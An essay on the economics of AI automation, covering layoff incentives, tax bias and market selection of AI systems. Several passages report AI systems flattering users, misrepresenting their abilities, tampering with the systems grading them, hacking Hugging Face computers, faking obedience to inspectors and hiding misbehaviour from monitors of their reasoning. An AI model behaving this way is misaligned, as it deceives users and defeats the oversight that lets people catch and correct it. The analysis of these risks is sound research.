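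The three terms in the brackets are, in order, the firm's savings, its share of the lost sales, and the cost of fitting AI into the business. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so this cost rises with each job. For the next job, it is k times the share already automated. In the example, that is $35 a day for a firm that has automated 35 percent of its jobs.

When one firm automates another job, the industry loses ℓ in sales, but all N firms share the loss equally. The firm therefore loses only ℓ/N, and it keeps automating until the next job would save it nothing:

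s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ = 0, so αᵢ = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss:

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k

Now suppose the government charges a tax τ on every automated job. Each firm stops at αᵢ = (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k. This equals the share that firms would choose together if τ + ℓ/N = ℓ, which gives the corrective tax:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

The tax makes each firm pay for the sales its layoffs cost the other firms.

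| Firms | Lost sales the firm bears per automated job | Share it automates | Share that maximises joint profit | Corrective tax per automated job | Profit gained per original job, without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35% | 35% | $0 | $6.13 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | 35% | $17.50 | $4.59 |
| 10 | $3.50 | 66.5% | 35% | $31.50 | $1.16 |

A monopolist needs no tax because it bears the whole loss in sales. With ten firms, each automates nearly twice as much as would be best for their joint profit, and most of the gain from automation disappears. On the last job it automates, a firm pays $30 for AI and $66.50 for integration to save a $100 wage. The $3.50 it gains just covers its own share of the lost sales, while the other nine firms lose a total of $31.50.

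Understanding the problem doesn't help a firm escape it. The equation for αᵢ doesn't include other firms' choices, so automating 66.5 percent is the best choice whether or not competitors hold back. If nine of the ten firms agreed to automate less, any of them could raise its profit by breaking the agreement.

Whether firms automate too much or too little depends on η. If laid-off workers moved to jobs that paid 20 percent more, η would be 1.2 and ℓ would be −$10. Each layoff would then increase other firms' sales, firms would automate too little, and with ten firms the right policy would be a subsidy of $9 for each job automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

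### Why better AI widens the gap

AI can improve by becoming cheaper or by producing more. In the model, cheaper AI raises s. The share that firms automate when each decides alone and the share they would choose together then rise by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same unless firms are already automating everything or nothing.

More productive AI does widen the gap. Imagine ten firms with a tenth of the market each. If one installs AI that doubles its output, its share rises to two elevenths, or about 18 percent, which gives it an extra reason to automate. But once the other nine do the same, each firm has paid for more automation and is back to a tenth of the market. In the model, customers' total spending depends on workers' incomes, so it doesn't rise when output doubles, and the price falls by half. The corrective tax would have to be higher than ℓ(1 − 1/N) to also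 remove the incentive to automate for market share.

Customers, however, now get twice as many goods for the same money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up profits and wages in dollars, understates this benefit. "Better AI widens the gap" therefore means that firms automate further past the level that would maximize their joint profit, and people could still be better off overall.

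The basic version of the model has a similar weakness. In it, AI and people produce the same amount, and firms always sell everything they make by lowering the price. When laid-off workers buy less, other customers buy the goods for less money, so the industry's owners lose revenue but no goods go to waste. Any waste would come from workers sitting idle while firms paid for machines to do work those workers could have done, and the studies of unemployment have found little sign of that so far.

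### Who spends the gains?

The model also depends on what happens to the money that no longer goes to workers. On the last job that one of the ten firms automates, the $100 wage is split into $30 for the AI supplier, $66.50 in integration costs and $3.50 for the owner. In the basic model, none of these payments leads to spending on the industry's products.

In reality, the integration money goes to programmers and consultants, and part of the AI bill goes to electricians who build data centres, all of whom buy things too. The laid-off worker's spending fell by $35, so total sales wouldn't fall if the people who received the $100 spent 35 percent of it on the industry's products. That is less than the 50 percent that workers in the example spend.

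Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test part of this objection by letting owners spend some of their profits. With ten firms, and owners who spend half their profits on the industry's products, the automated share in their model falls only from 66.5 to 63.6 percent. The effect is small because integration costs leave the owner with little profit on the last few jobs. But the model still treats those costs as money that disappears rather than as somebody's income, so this version doesn't answer the objection.

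Rich owners tend to save more of an extra dollar than workers, so some spending might still be lost. Banks and investors would lend part of those savings to people who spend them, and a central bank could cut interest rates to encourage this, but the model has neither banks nor a central bank. The trap is most plausible when layoffs happen faster than new spending can replace what was lost.

If the model is right, profits should fall in competitive industries during mass layoffs, which economists can check. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking first at customer support, business software and the back offices of banks. They say layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough for a proper test, and they describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis that has already begun. Their theory is clear, but so far there is no direct evidence that the effect is large.

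### Automating to avoid paying good wages

A firm may also automate because its workers are well paid. Economists use the word "rent" for the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a technician earns $50 an hour but could earn only $35 in another job, and a machine can do the work for $45. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the technician loses the $15 rent. The country loses $10 overall, because it uses $45 worth of equipment to free a worker whose time is worth $35 elsewhere.

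Acemoglu and colleagues think managers have this incentive wherever a successful product depends on specialised workers, and especially where the managers are in conflict with a union. Surveillance can serve the same purpose, because an employer who can enforce effort by watching staff has less need to encourage it with good pay. A call-centre company in Colombia has used AI to watch staff through cameras in their homes and report anyone who eats at the desk or looks at a phone.

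This argument has the best evidence in this debate, although the evidence predates modern AI. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the United States from 1980 to 2016 and found that firms tended to automate jobs with high rents. The paper estimated that the resulting waste offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. Nobody has shown that chatbots and agents follow the same pattern. Some rents come at customers' expense, as when a licensing rule keeps competitors out of a trade, and automation that removes such rents may well be worthwhile.

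### Taxes that favour machines

American employers and employees each pay 7.65 percent of wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, though the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings in 2026. Companies don't pay these taxes on machines. Since 2025 they have also been able to deduct the full price of equipment and most purchased software from their taxable profit immediately. Wages were already immediately deductible, so this deduction alone only gives machines the same treatment. But a company that borrows to buy equipment can often deduct the interest as well, which can turn the tax on profit into a subsidy for the equipment.

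Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, combined these rules with income taxes and other provisions. They estimated an effective tax of 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labour and about 5 percent on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. Their estimate is probably still roughly right, because Congress has since restored the immediate deduction that applied when they made it.

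The difference in tax rates is well documented, but its effect on AI is much less certain. An employee with a salary of $60,000 costs the employer $64,590 after payroll tax. An AI system that did the same job for $62,000 would save the employer money only because of the tax. If the system cost $6,000, the employer would buy it under almost any tax rules. Tax bias therefore matters most for machines that are only slightly better value than people, and least for the cheap, capable AI that worries workers most. Some of the tax also pays for workers' own pensions, so it isn't purely a penalty on employing them.

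### Developers' habits and beliefs

Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the companies that build AI. Leading developers know how to make automation software and sell it to large businesses, so they keep doing it. Start-ups that build on these developers' systems, or hope to sell to them, have reason to do the same. Tools that help experts may take years to develop, and some workers resist them because they don't want to learn a new way of working.

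The evidence that markets produce too much automation is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on what they call anecdotal evidence. They also call their view that firms neglect pro-worker tools an "informal assessment". They concede that such tools might be less profitable, and that if customers want them, developers should eventually supply them. Anthropic's figures suggest that a company can sell the same model both to automate work and to assist workers, though Anthropic's products for delegating whole tasks have grown quickly.

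Finally, they suspect that ideology leads AI researchers to treat AGI as the field's highest goal and neglect machines that would help people. OpenAI's charter is good evidence that AGI is an important goal, but it can't show what developers would have built without that goal. Investors who expect AGI within a few years also have a commercial reason to avoid tools for human experts, since those tools might soon be obsolete. They may be wrong about the date, but that would be a forecasting error rather than a cost that the market ignores.

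The slowdown in junior hiring suggests that firms may also automate too much beginners' work, a problem with a clearer economic cause. Neely describes a company that decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Junior analysts learn which results to distrust by writing those queries. A company that pays for this training may lose the analyst to a competitor, so each company would prefer to let others do it. If AI removes the routine work that used to cover the cost of training, the industry could run short of experienced analysts ten years later. This explanation is plausible, but the hiring studies don't measure the effect.

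### What the market fails to price

Gans complained that Acemoglu and colleagues' policy proposals had no obvious connection to a bias in the market, and asked advocates to identify what the market fails to price. The layoff trap meets this demand exactly because it puts a figure on the cost, although the figure depends on doubtful assumptions. The loss of training and automation to avoid rents also meet it. The tax bias is a cost that governments created, which makes it easier to identify. Developers' habits and their attachment to AGI don't meet Gans's standard, because nobody has said who bears the unpriced cost or how large it is.

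Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress*, first presented in 2020 and since revised, argues that there is a reason to steer technology even if every price is right, because an efficient market can still leave many workers poor. If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it should let firms choose whatever technology produces the most and then share the proceeds. But redistribution is costly, because taxes discourage some activity and programmes need staff, so steering is better when it helps workers at a lower cost.

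Suppose one technology adds $100 to the economy, all of which goes to owners, and another adds $80, split equally between workers and owners. Under the first technology, the government could tax owners to give workers the same $40 they would get under the second. If 20 cents of every dollar taxed is lost along the way, the government must take $50, which leaves owners with $50. Owners are then $10 better off than under the second technology and workers are no worse off, so the first is better. If 50 cents of every dollar is lost, the government must take $80, which leaves owners with $20, so the second is better. The two are equal when a third of the money is lost.

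Brynjolfsson doubts that governments would keep paying people whose work had lost its value. This doubt strengthens the case for steering, because government payments that may stop are worth less than a wage. But Korinek and Stiglitz find that as machines improve, steering first becomes more valuable, because more workers need help, and later becomes less valuable. Beyond some point, human work is worth so little that even technology designed to complement it barely raises wages, and a government would do better to focus on redistribution.

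## What markets select for in AI systems

An employer who decides to automate a job still has to choose between competing machines. Some people who think competition settles everything argue that this choice has little to do with intelligence or usefulness, and that the machines that win are the ones that spread, whatever they do for people. If they are right, hopes for superintelligence and for helpful assistants are both poor guides to what companies will build.

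Markets select AI systems through the decisions of people who buy, fund, copy and abandon products. Which systems succeed depends on who these people are, what they know about a product, and what happens to them if it is bad.

### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find all three in ordinary markets. Companies sell different products, customers keep some and drop others, and new products are based on old ones. AI fits this pattern because developers reuse code, data and methods from one model in the next. Companies also copy their rivals, so AI lineages mix more than those of most animals.

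Several groups select among AI systems using different information, so a model can please any one group and disappoint the rest. Developers compare versions the public never sees, mostly by test scores. Investors look at sales, and purchasing managers compare prices for products that other staff will have to use. Users mainly see the conversation on the screen.

AI systems could also do some of the selecting, for instance if agents chose which other agents to hire. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a summary of their work by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

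### Machines that flatter

Nesse (2015), in the Edge essay *Will Thinking Machines Evolve To Be As Wonderful As Dogs*, expected AI systems to be selected mainly according to human preferences. Nesse directed a centre for evolution and medicine at Arizona State University. He compared online content to snack food. Companies repeatedly vary both and keep whatever sells, so both become hard to resist.

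Nesse predicted that thinking machines would develop the same way. People dislike know-it-alls, so they would prefer a computer that supported their football team and gently kept them from making foolish remarks. If the police stopped them for speeding, the computer would blame the police and apologise for playing fast music. Machines that nagged would lose out to machines that expressed admiration for their owners. Nesse didn't think this was all bad, since thousands of years of similar selection gave us dogs, and he thought people might have to become kinder to compete with the machines.

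In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed foolish plans. OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that people in its trials had seemed to like the new version. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a more capable model, but so many users missed GPT-4o's warmth that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

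These users cared what the machine did for them, but they chose something they enjoyed, which isn't always what is good for them. The April update was crude enough for people to notice and complain, but complaints are a poor defence against the machine Nesse imagined, which guided its owner so subtly that the owner took credit for its ideas.

### A market in arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses a small artificial market because selection is hard to separate from everything else that happens in a real one. Twenty AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents differed only in their system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each question.

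Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

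Nobody told the agents about the payments, the fines or the possibility of bankruptcy. They had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan or scheme. The copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either.

Repeatedly rewriting a prompt might change it in some direction even without a market. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version with no money, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

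| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per question, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Each token costs 1 | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The market that charged for tokens produced agents that were nearly always wrong, although no rule rewarded mistakes. Claude is much better at long sums when it writes out the steps, so agents that skipped the steps saved money but became less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82.

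The inherited text was in plain English, so the researchers could read what had evolved. Prompts from the late rounds of the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The other market produced "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the token market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from the same founder.

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the version without payments. This could have been chance, but it suggests that Claude tends to write more careful prompts whatever the incentives. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have nothing to do with selection. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute that market's higher accuracy to selection, but not its greater use of tokens. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence of selection because it went against this tendency.

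Selection was also incomplete there. Agents earned 100 per answer and spent 160 on average in the last round, so the typical agent was still losing money.

The experiment uses one model and one kind of task, and its agents never trade, negotiate or set prices. The researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot, and they chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and length go together. The main limitation is that no customer in the token market needs the right answer. The experiment shows that selection can ruin a quality that buyers don't reward, but it doesn't measure how often real buyers fail to pay for quality.

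Other pairs of traits may be harder to anticipate. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which training models for human approval made them more sycophantic and less accurate. They also describe an experiment in which agents that competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so.

### How much a mistake has to cost

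Most real customers care about both accuracy and price. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that charged for both, but their averages allow a rough estimate of which agents would win. If a wrong answer costs the buyer F, the expected cost per question is:

Careful agents: 443 + 0.06F

Terse agents: 160 + 0.90F

The two are equal when F is about 337. Buyers should pay for the careful agents if a wrong answer would cost them more than that, and take the terse ones otherwise. So a customer who declines the most capable AI can be making a reasonable choice. A mistake in a birthday poem costs almost nothing, while one in payment software can cost a great deal. OpenAI's heavy use of costly agents in its own research makes sense only because ability is worth a lot there.

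Buyers can act only on the mistakes they notice. Suppose each mistake costs 500 and the buyer notices half of them. The careful agents actually cost 473 per question and the terse ones 610, but to this buyer they appear to cost 458 and 385. The buyer therefore picks the terse agents and loses 137 per question. With these figures, a buyer has to notice about two-thirds of the mistakes to choose correctly.

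Test scores don't solve this problem, because a system can be very capable and still untrustworthy. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in a separate evaluation that year, about 1,200 of the company's agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A mathematician could check the Navier–Stokes proof and rely on it, but a company would learn very little from it about whether to trust similar agents with its passwords.

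### Wild animals or dogs?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection will favour selfish AI, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they have intentions.

Hendrycks starts from biology, where selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival and offspring first. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between animals that can return a favour. People aren't related to AI systems, and may have little to offer them in return once the systems are far more capable. Hendrycks then argues that people will have less and less control over which systems spread, because competition will push companies and governments to adopt the agents that beat their rivals' agents. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Hendrycks writes that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking,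 and follow weak moral constraints". For instance, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught.

Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions can be met regardless of who selects or why. Spaniels meet them as fully as wolves do, but breeders chose spaniels for obedience and often killed dogs that bit people. Selection by people with a purpose needn't produce the selfish animals that blind selection tends to produce. Boudry and Friederich considered AI a domesticated species because, when they wrote, people decided which AI systems to train, release and withdraw.

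They don't claim that domesticated means safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. But they doubt that ordinary market competition would produce such systems.

Their best evidence comes from aviation. Flying has become much safer over decades of hard competition between airlines, because passengers and regulators insisted on safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards.

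Boudry and Friederich consider two reasons why AI might be different. It has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and its developers don't understand how their models work inside. They answer that breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about DNA, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

This answer works for traits a breeder can observe, such as whether a dog bites. But a developer often judges a model by tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked the test itself. Boudry and Friederich recognise that an AI which understood the criteria might hide its motives, but say this assumes the selfishness Hendrycks needs to explain. Their point about how selfishness begins is fair, but it is less reassuring if ordinary training has already produced some deceptive systems, because those that go undetected will pass the tests.

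The comparison with aviation also depends on who gets hurt. Passengers choose the airline and are on the plane if it crashes, whereas the buyer of a fighting dog may be happy with it while the neighbours are terrified. Breeders select for what they want, so breeding protects other people only if the breeder cares about them or is accountable to them.

The dispute continued in 2026, when Boudry described evolvable AI as "domesticated, not feral" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller and colleagues replied that the threat was too serious to judge by intuition. Two mathematical models give some idea of what each side would have to show.

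### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether market prices could keep self-copying machines under control. In their model, a firm supplies a machine with electricity, and the machine's software determines how much of the output is new machines with the same software and how much is consumer goods. The economy works best when each machine makes one new machine to replace itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods.

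Suppose that a copying error produces a few machines with a slightly higher h. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of these machines can fall to zero. A firm then has no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply, and they never take over. Perfect transparency makes the right prices possible, but the faulty machines would still spread if all machines sold for the same price.

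If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. Machines with a higher h leave more copies and displace the others. The only stable result is an economy in which machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume.

Ely and Szentes were most interested in the case between these two, in which buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many copies each machine made. Suppose the measurement can be wrong by at most a. A reading above 1 + a then proves that a machine is faulty. Even if the market destroyed all the offspring of every machine it caught, the faulty kind would multiply in each generation by:

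h × G(1 + a − h)

G is the probability that the measurement error is no larger than the amount in brackets, so it is the machine's chance of escaping detection. For example, suppose errors never exceed a tenth of a machine and become steadily rarer as they get larger.

| New machines per machine (h) | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
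| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |

A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies dies out, but one that makes only 1 percent too many gains more from the extra copies than it loses through detection. Ely and Szentes prove that some machine can gain this way however precise the measurement is, so the efficient economy is unstable unless transparency is perfect.

The theorem does not specify how long this takes. In the example, the faulty machines take about 140 generations to double in number relative to the rest. With measurements ten times as precise, doubling would take about 14,000 generations, which leaves plenty of time to find a better test. The proof also assumes that the largest errors are vanishingly rare. If errors of every size up to the limit were equally likely, even a small excess would noticeably raise the chance of detection, and the proof would fail for precise measurements.

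People in this model can unplug machines but can't rewrite the software, so it leaves out the breeder that Boudry and Friederich rely on. But the model does show the kind of fault a breeder is most likely to miss, a small one that gives the system an advantage every time it copies itself.

### When helpful machines survive

Lo and Zhao asked whether AI that sacrifices some of its own growth to help people could outcompete AI that doesn't. They start from the fact that copies of the same model share software and data centres, so a single fault can stop them all at once. People then decide which copies to repair. If they favour copies that have helped them, the growth a copy gives up to help people works as insurance against these faults.

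In the basic model, a copy either devotes everything it earns to making more copies or gives up a fraction c to provide a service to people. The share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is:

Helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)R/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation (one cycle of training and release). The accuracy of people's repairs is s, where 1 means they always favour helpful copies and 0.5 means they can't tell the difference. R is the AI's ability to repair itself divided by people's ability to repair it. A negative result means no helpful behaviour survives, and a result above 1 means all behaviour is helpful.

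The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what selfish copies gain from people's mistakes, and the third is what an AI gains from not needing people. With a 5 percent chance of failure and a service that costs 10 percent of earnings, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of repairs (s) | AI's capacity for self-repair (R) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
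| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% or less | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 100% | 0.53 or more | 0% |

Neither dependence on people nor accurate judgment by people is enough by itself to make AI helpful. In this example, an AI that can't repair itself at all still won't evolve to be helpful if people repair the wrong copies 30 percent of the time. In the last row, people judge perfectly, but helpful AI still doesn't evolve.

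Both conditions can weaken over time. An AI family may do better by investing in its own repairs than by earning people's help. It also takes effort for people to tell helpful AI from the rest, and if everyone shares the benefits, those who skip that effort do better than those who make it. Even where some helpful behaviour survives, it may not be enough to stop the human population from shrinking as AI becomes more abundant.

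Punishing AI systems that fail inspection favours honest ones only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. In Lo and Zhao's example, inspectors misjudge 10 percent of systems. Obeying the rules reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking obedience reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping inspection altogether reduces it by 20 percent. Honest systems grow fastest if the penalty for a failed inspection is between about 12 and 56 percent of growth. A weaker penalty doesn't deter anyone, and a stronger one hurts honest systems that inspectors misjudge, while systems that fake obedience always pass. Lo and Zhao cite a real case in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

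These results are bleaker than today's market warrants, because Lo and Zhao derive most of them on the assumption that people repair AI but never pay it in normal times. They also analyse payment, and there the condition is much easier to meet. Every copy becomes helpful if:

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

B is the reward as a fraction of what a copy would otherwise earn. If buyers reward the right systems 90 percent of the time and helping costs 10 percent of earnings, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. AI companies depend on customers every day, not just after a breakdown, so this is probably the better description of the present. The bleaker results would matter more if AI systems could earn money and run data centres by themselves. Lo and Zhao present all their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved.

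### Who notices, and who pays

Lo and Zhao's condition for payment and the prices in the arithmetic market support the same conclusion. Selection doesn't depend on intelligence or people's interests when buyers can't tell machines apart or when someone else suffers the consequences. Otherwise, buyers pay for more intelligence only while it is worth the price, and they drop machines that fail them. This claim is much narrower than the claim about machines that win simply by spreading, but it still covers a lot of AI.

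With flattery, the buyer sees the product but not the harm. A person who asks a chatbot about a business plan enjoys the praise immediately, but may lose their savings two years later and never blame the chatbot. Reviews and ratings collected right after the conversation would make this worse.

In other cases the AI's mistakes don't hurt the buyer. Suppose a landlord uses AI to choose between 200 applicants for a flat. A cheap system that wrongly rejects 30 good tenants can still find a tenant who pays the rent, so the landlord has no reason to buy a more accurate system. The 30 people wrongly rejected would have paid for more accuracy, but they weren't the customers, and most of them will never know that a machine made the mistake.

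## Can policy change which machines get built?

The landlord would want a more accurate system if rejected tenants could find out what had happened and sue. Governments can change what the market rewards because they decide who can sue, what employers pay in tax and what public hospitals buy. It's harder to say whether this changes which machines developers build, partly because people who argue about it have different goals. A government may want to stop a technology, delay it, or shift investment towards an alternative. Barnett and colleagues mostly discuss stopping a technology and Drago mostly discusses shifting investment, so each can be right about their own examples.

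### Stopping, delaying and shifting

Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and nobody has produced a verified human clone, although researchers cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later. But Barnett and colleagues point out that the benefits of cloning are so distant that countries lost nothing to others by holding back.

Nuclear power brings benefits much sooner, yet Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. It could do so because it had coal, gas, wind and solar power, and could buy electricity from its neighbours. The ban also applied only in Germany, and France still gets most of its electricity from reactors. Barnett and colleagues, in a passage Drago quotes, call nuclear weapons the true test of restraint because nothing else can do what they do.

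Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have had mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Most other countries have signed a treaty that forbids them to build any, and inspectors can watch the large plants that make the material for bombs. Some countries relied on an ally's weapons instead of building their own. These measures seem to have slowed the spread, but they didn't disarm the leading powers. A similar result for superintelligence would be poor if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

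The United States used export rules to delay the spread of encryption, but software was too easy to copy. Supporters of one program, PGP, printed its code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

Renewable energy is the best example of policy shifting investment. Starting in 2000, Germany guaranteed people who supplied solar power high prices for twenty years. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built bigger factories and got better at making panels, and their price fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s. Governments made solar power competitive, but the world went on burning enormous amounts of the coal it was meant to replace.

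| Technology | Aim | Advantage to a country that goes ahead | Ease of detection | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Stop | Very small | Hard | Other fertility treatments |
| Nuclear power | Stop, in some countries | Moderate | Easy | Coal, gas, renewables, imports |
| Nuclear weapons | Stop the spread | Very large | Fairly easy | An ally's protection |
| Encryption | Delay the spread | Large | Very hard | Few |
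| Renewable energy | Shift investment | Cheap power, once costs have fallen | Not needed | Fossil fuels |
| Superintelligence | Stop or delay | Possibly decisive | Easier while it needs huge data centres | Specialised tools, for some uses |
| AI that replaces workers | Shift investment | Lower costs | Hard, since one model can replace or assist | AI assistants, where people still add something |

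Superintelligence is most like nuclear weapons in the advantage it might bring, but once someone could copy a finished model, it would be hard to control, like encryption. Aguirre's limits on computing assume that training will remain as easy to detect as a uranium plant, which looks less likely since Kaplan published his figures. AI that replaces workers is more like coal because it has a partial substitute, AI that complements workers, which a country can promote without inspecting anyone.

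### Fuel prices and car patents

Economists have measured how well governments can redirect invention in the car industry, where patents show what firms are working on. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles "clean" and those for combustion engines "dirty". To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

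Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for every firm, because much else changed between years of expensive fuel and years of cheap fuel, and comparing only those years would prove little. Firms faced different prices because countries changed their fuel taxes at different times and each firm sells in a different mix of countries. The calculation weighted each country's fuel price by the patents the firm had taken out there before 1986. If a firm had filed twice as many patents in the United States as in Germany, American prices counted for about twice as much.

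When a firm's fuel price was 10 percent higher, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Government spending on clean transport research had no measurable effect, which is discouraging for efforts to steer AI with grants, but the data didn't show which firms received the money.

*Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) repeated the analysis for 2000 to 2016 and separated fuel taxes from limits on the average emissions of new cars. A 10 percent higher fuel tax was associated with almost 3 percent more clean patents, though this result was sensitive to the statistical method. The emission limits had a more reliable effect, mostly on electric and hydrogen vehicles. Rozendaal and Vollebergh estimate that a worldwide requirement in 2017 that all new cars be emission-free by 2035 would have raised clean patenting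 by about 20 percent, the same effect as a 67 percent increase in fuel taxes.

They found no sign that either policy reduced dirty patents. Firms could still meet the limits with better petrol engines, and they evidently expected to keep selling them. If AI followed this pattern, a successful policy would lead to more tools for nurses and mechanics without slowing the development of machines meant to replace them.

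Customers can also redirect invention. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* examined 8,562 car-industry firms that filed patents between 1998 and 2012. Firms whose markets had more environmentally minded people were more likely to produce clean inventions, especially where competition was strong. Competition therefore strengthens the influence of buyers' preferences. This is less encouraging for workers than for the climate, because employers, rather than workers, buy most workplace AI.

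Policy could influence which cars got built more easily than it can influence which AI gets built, for two reasons. First, a government can tax petrol by the litre, but automation has no comparable unit to tax. Second, the theory behind these studies requires clean and dirty cars to be substitutes, so that making one more expensive sends customers to the other. If the same AI model runs both the Automator and the mechanic's Assistant, a tax on computing would make both products more expensive, and it might hurt the Assistant more if customers value it less.

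### When wages rise, inventors automate

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hemous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) identifies automation patents in machinery and compares them with wages in the countries where the inventors' customers operated, using data on 41 countries. Inventors patented more automation when low-skill wages rose, but not more machinery of other kinds. An earlier version, *Induced Automation* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2022), reports that automation patents rose by 2 to 5 percent for each 1 percent rise in those wages.

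These large effects create a problem for people who want to help workers. Higher minimum wages and stronger unions would raise pay but also encourage inventors to replace the workers who receive it. Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s, which loosened employment rules and cut benefits for the long-term unemployed, had the opposite effect. Firms that depended on the German market then produced less automation, according to AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*. A government can apparently discourage automation by keeping wages low, but few workers would want that.

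A cut in payroll tax avoids this conflict, because it makes workers cheaper to employ without reducing their pay. Abolishing the 7.65 percent that American employers pay would lower the cost of labour by about 7 percent. If the 2-to-5 estimate applied, inventors who sold only to American employers would produce between 14 and 31 percent fewer automation patents. That range is probably too high for AI, because the estimate comes from machinery and low-skill wages. The researchers call for more work on how high-skill wages affect AI.

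### Why acting early costs less

Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence, meaning that a firm's past inventions influence what it invents next. Firms with more clean patents went on to file more clean patents, and the same was true of dirty patents. Inventors were also influenced by what other firms invented in the countries where they worked.

This makes delay expensive. Suppose developers have 100 units of know-how in automation and 50 in tools for experts, and both grow by 20 percent a year because success attracts money and talent. A government that wanted to close the gap would have to pay for 50 more units of know-how in expert tools today, or about 124 if it waited five years.

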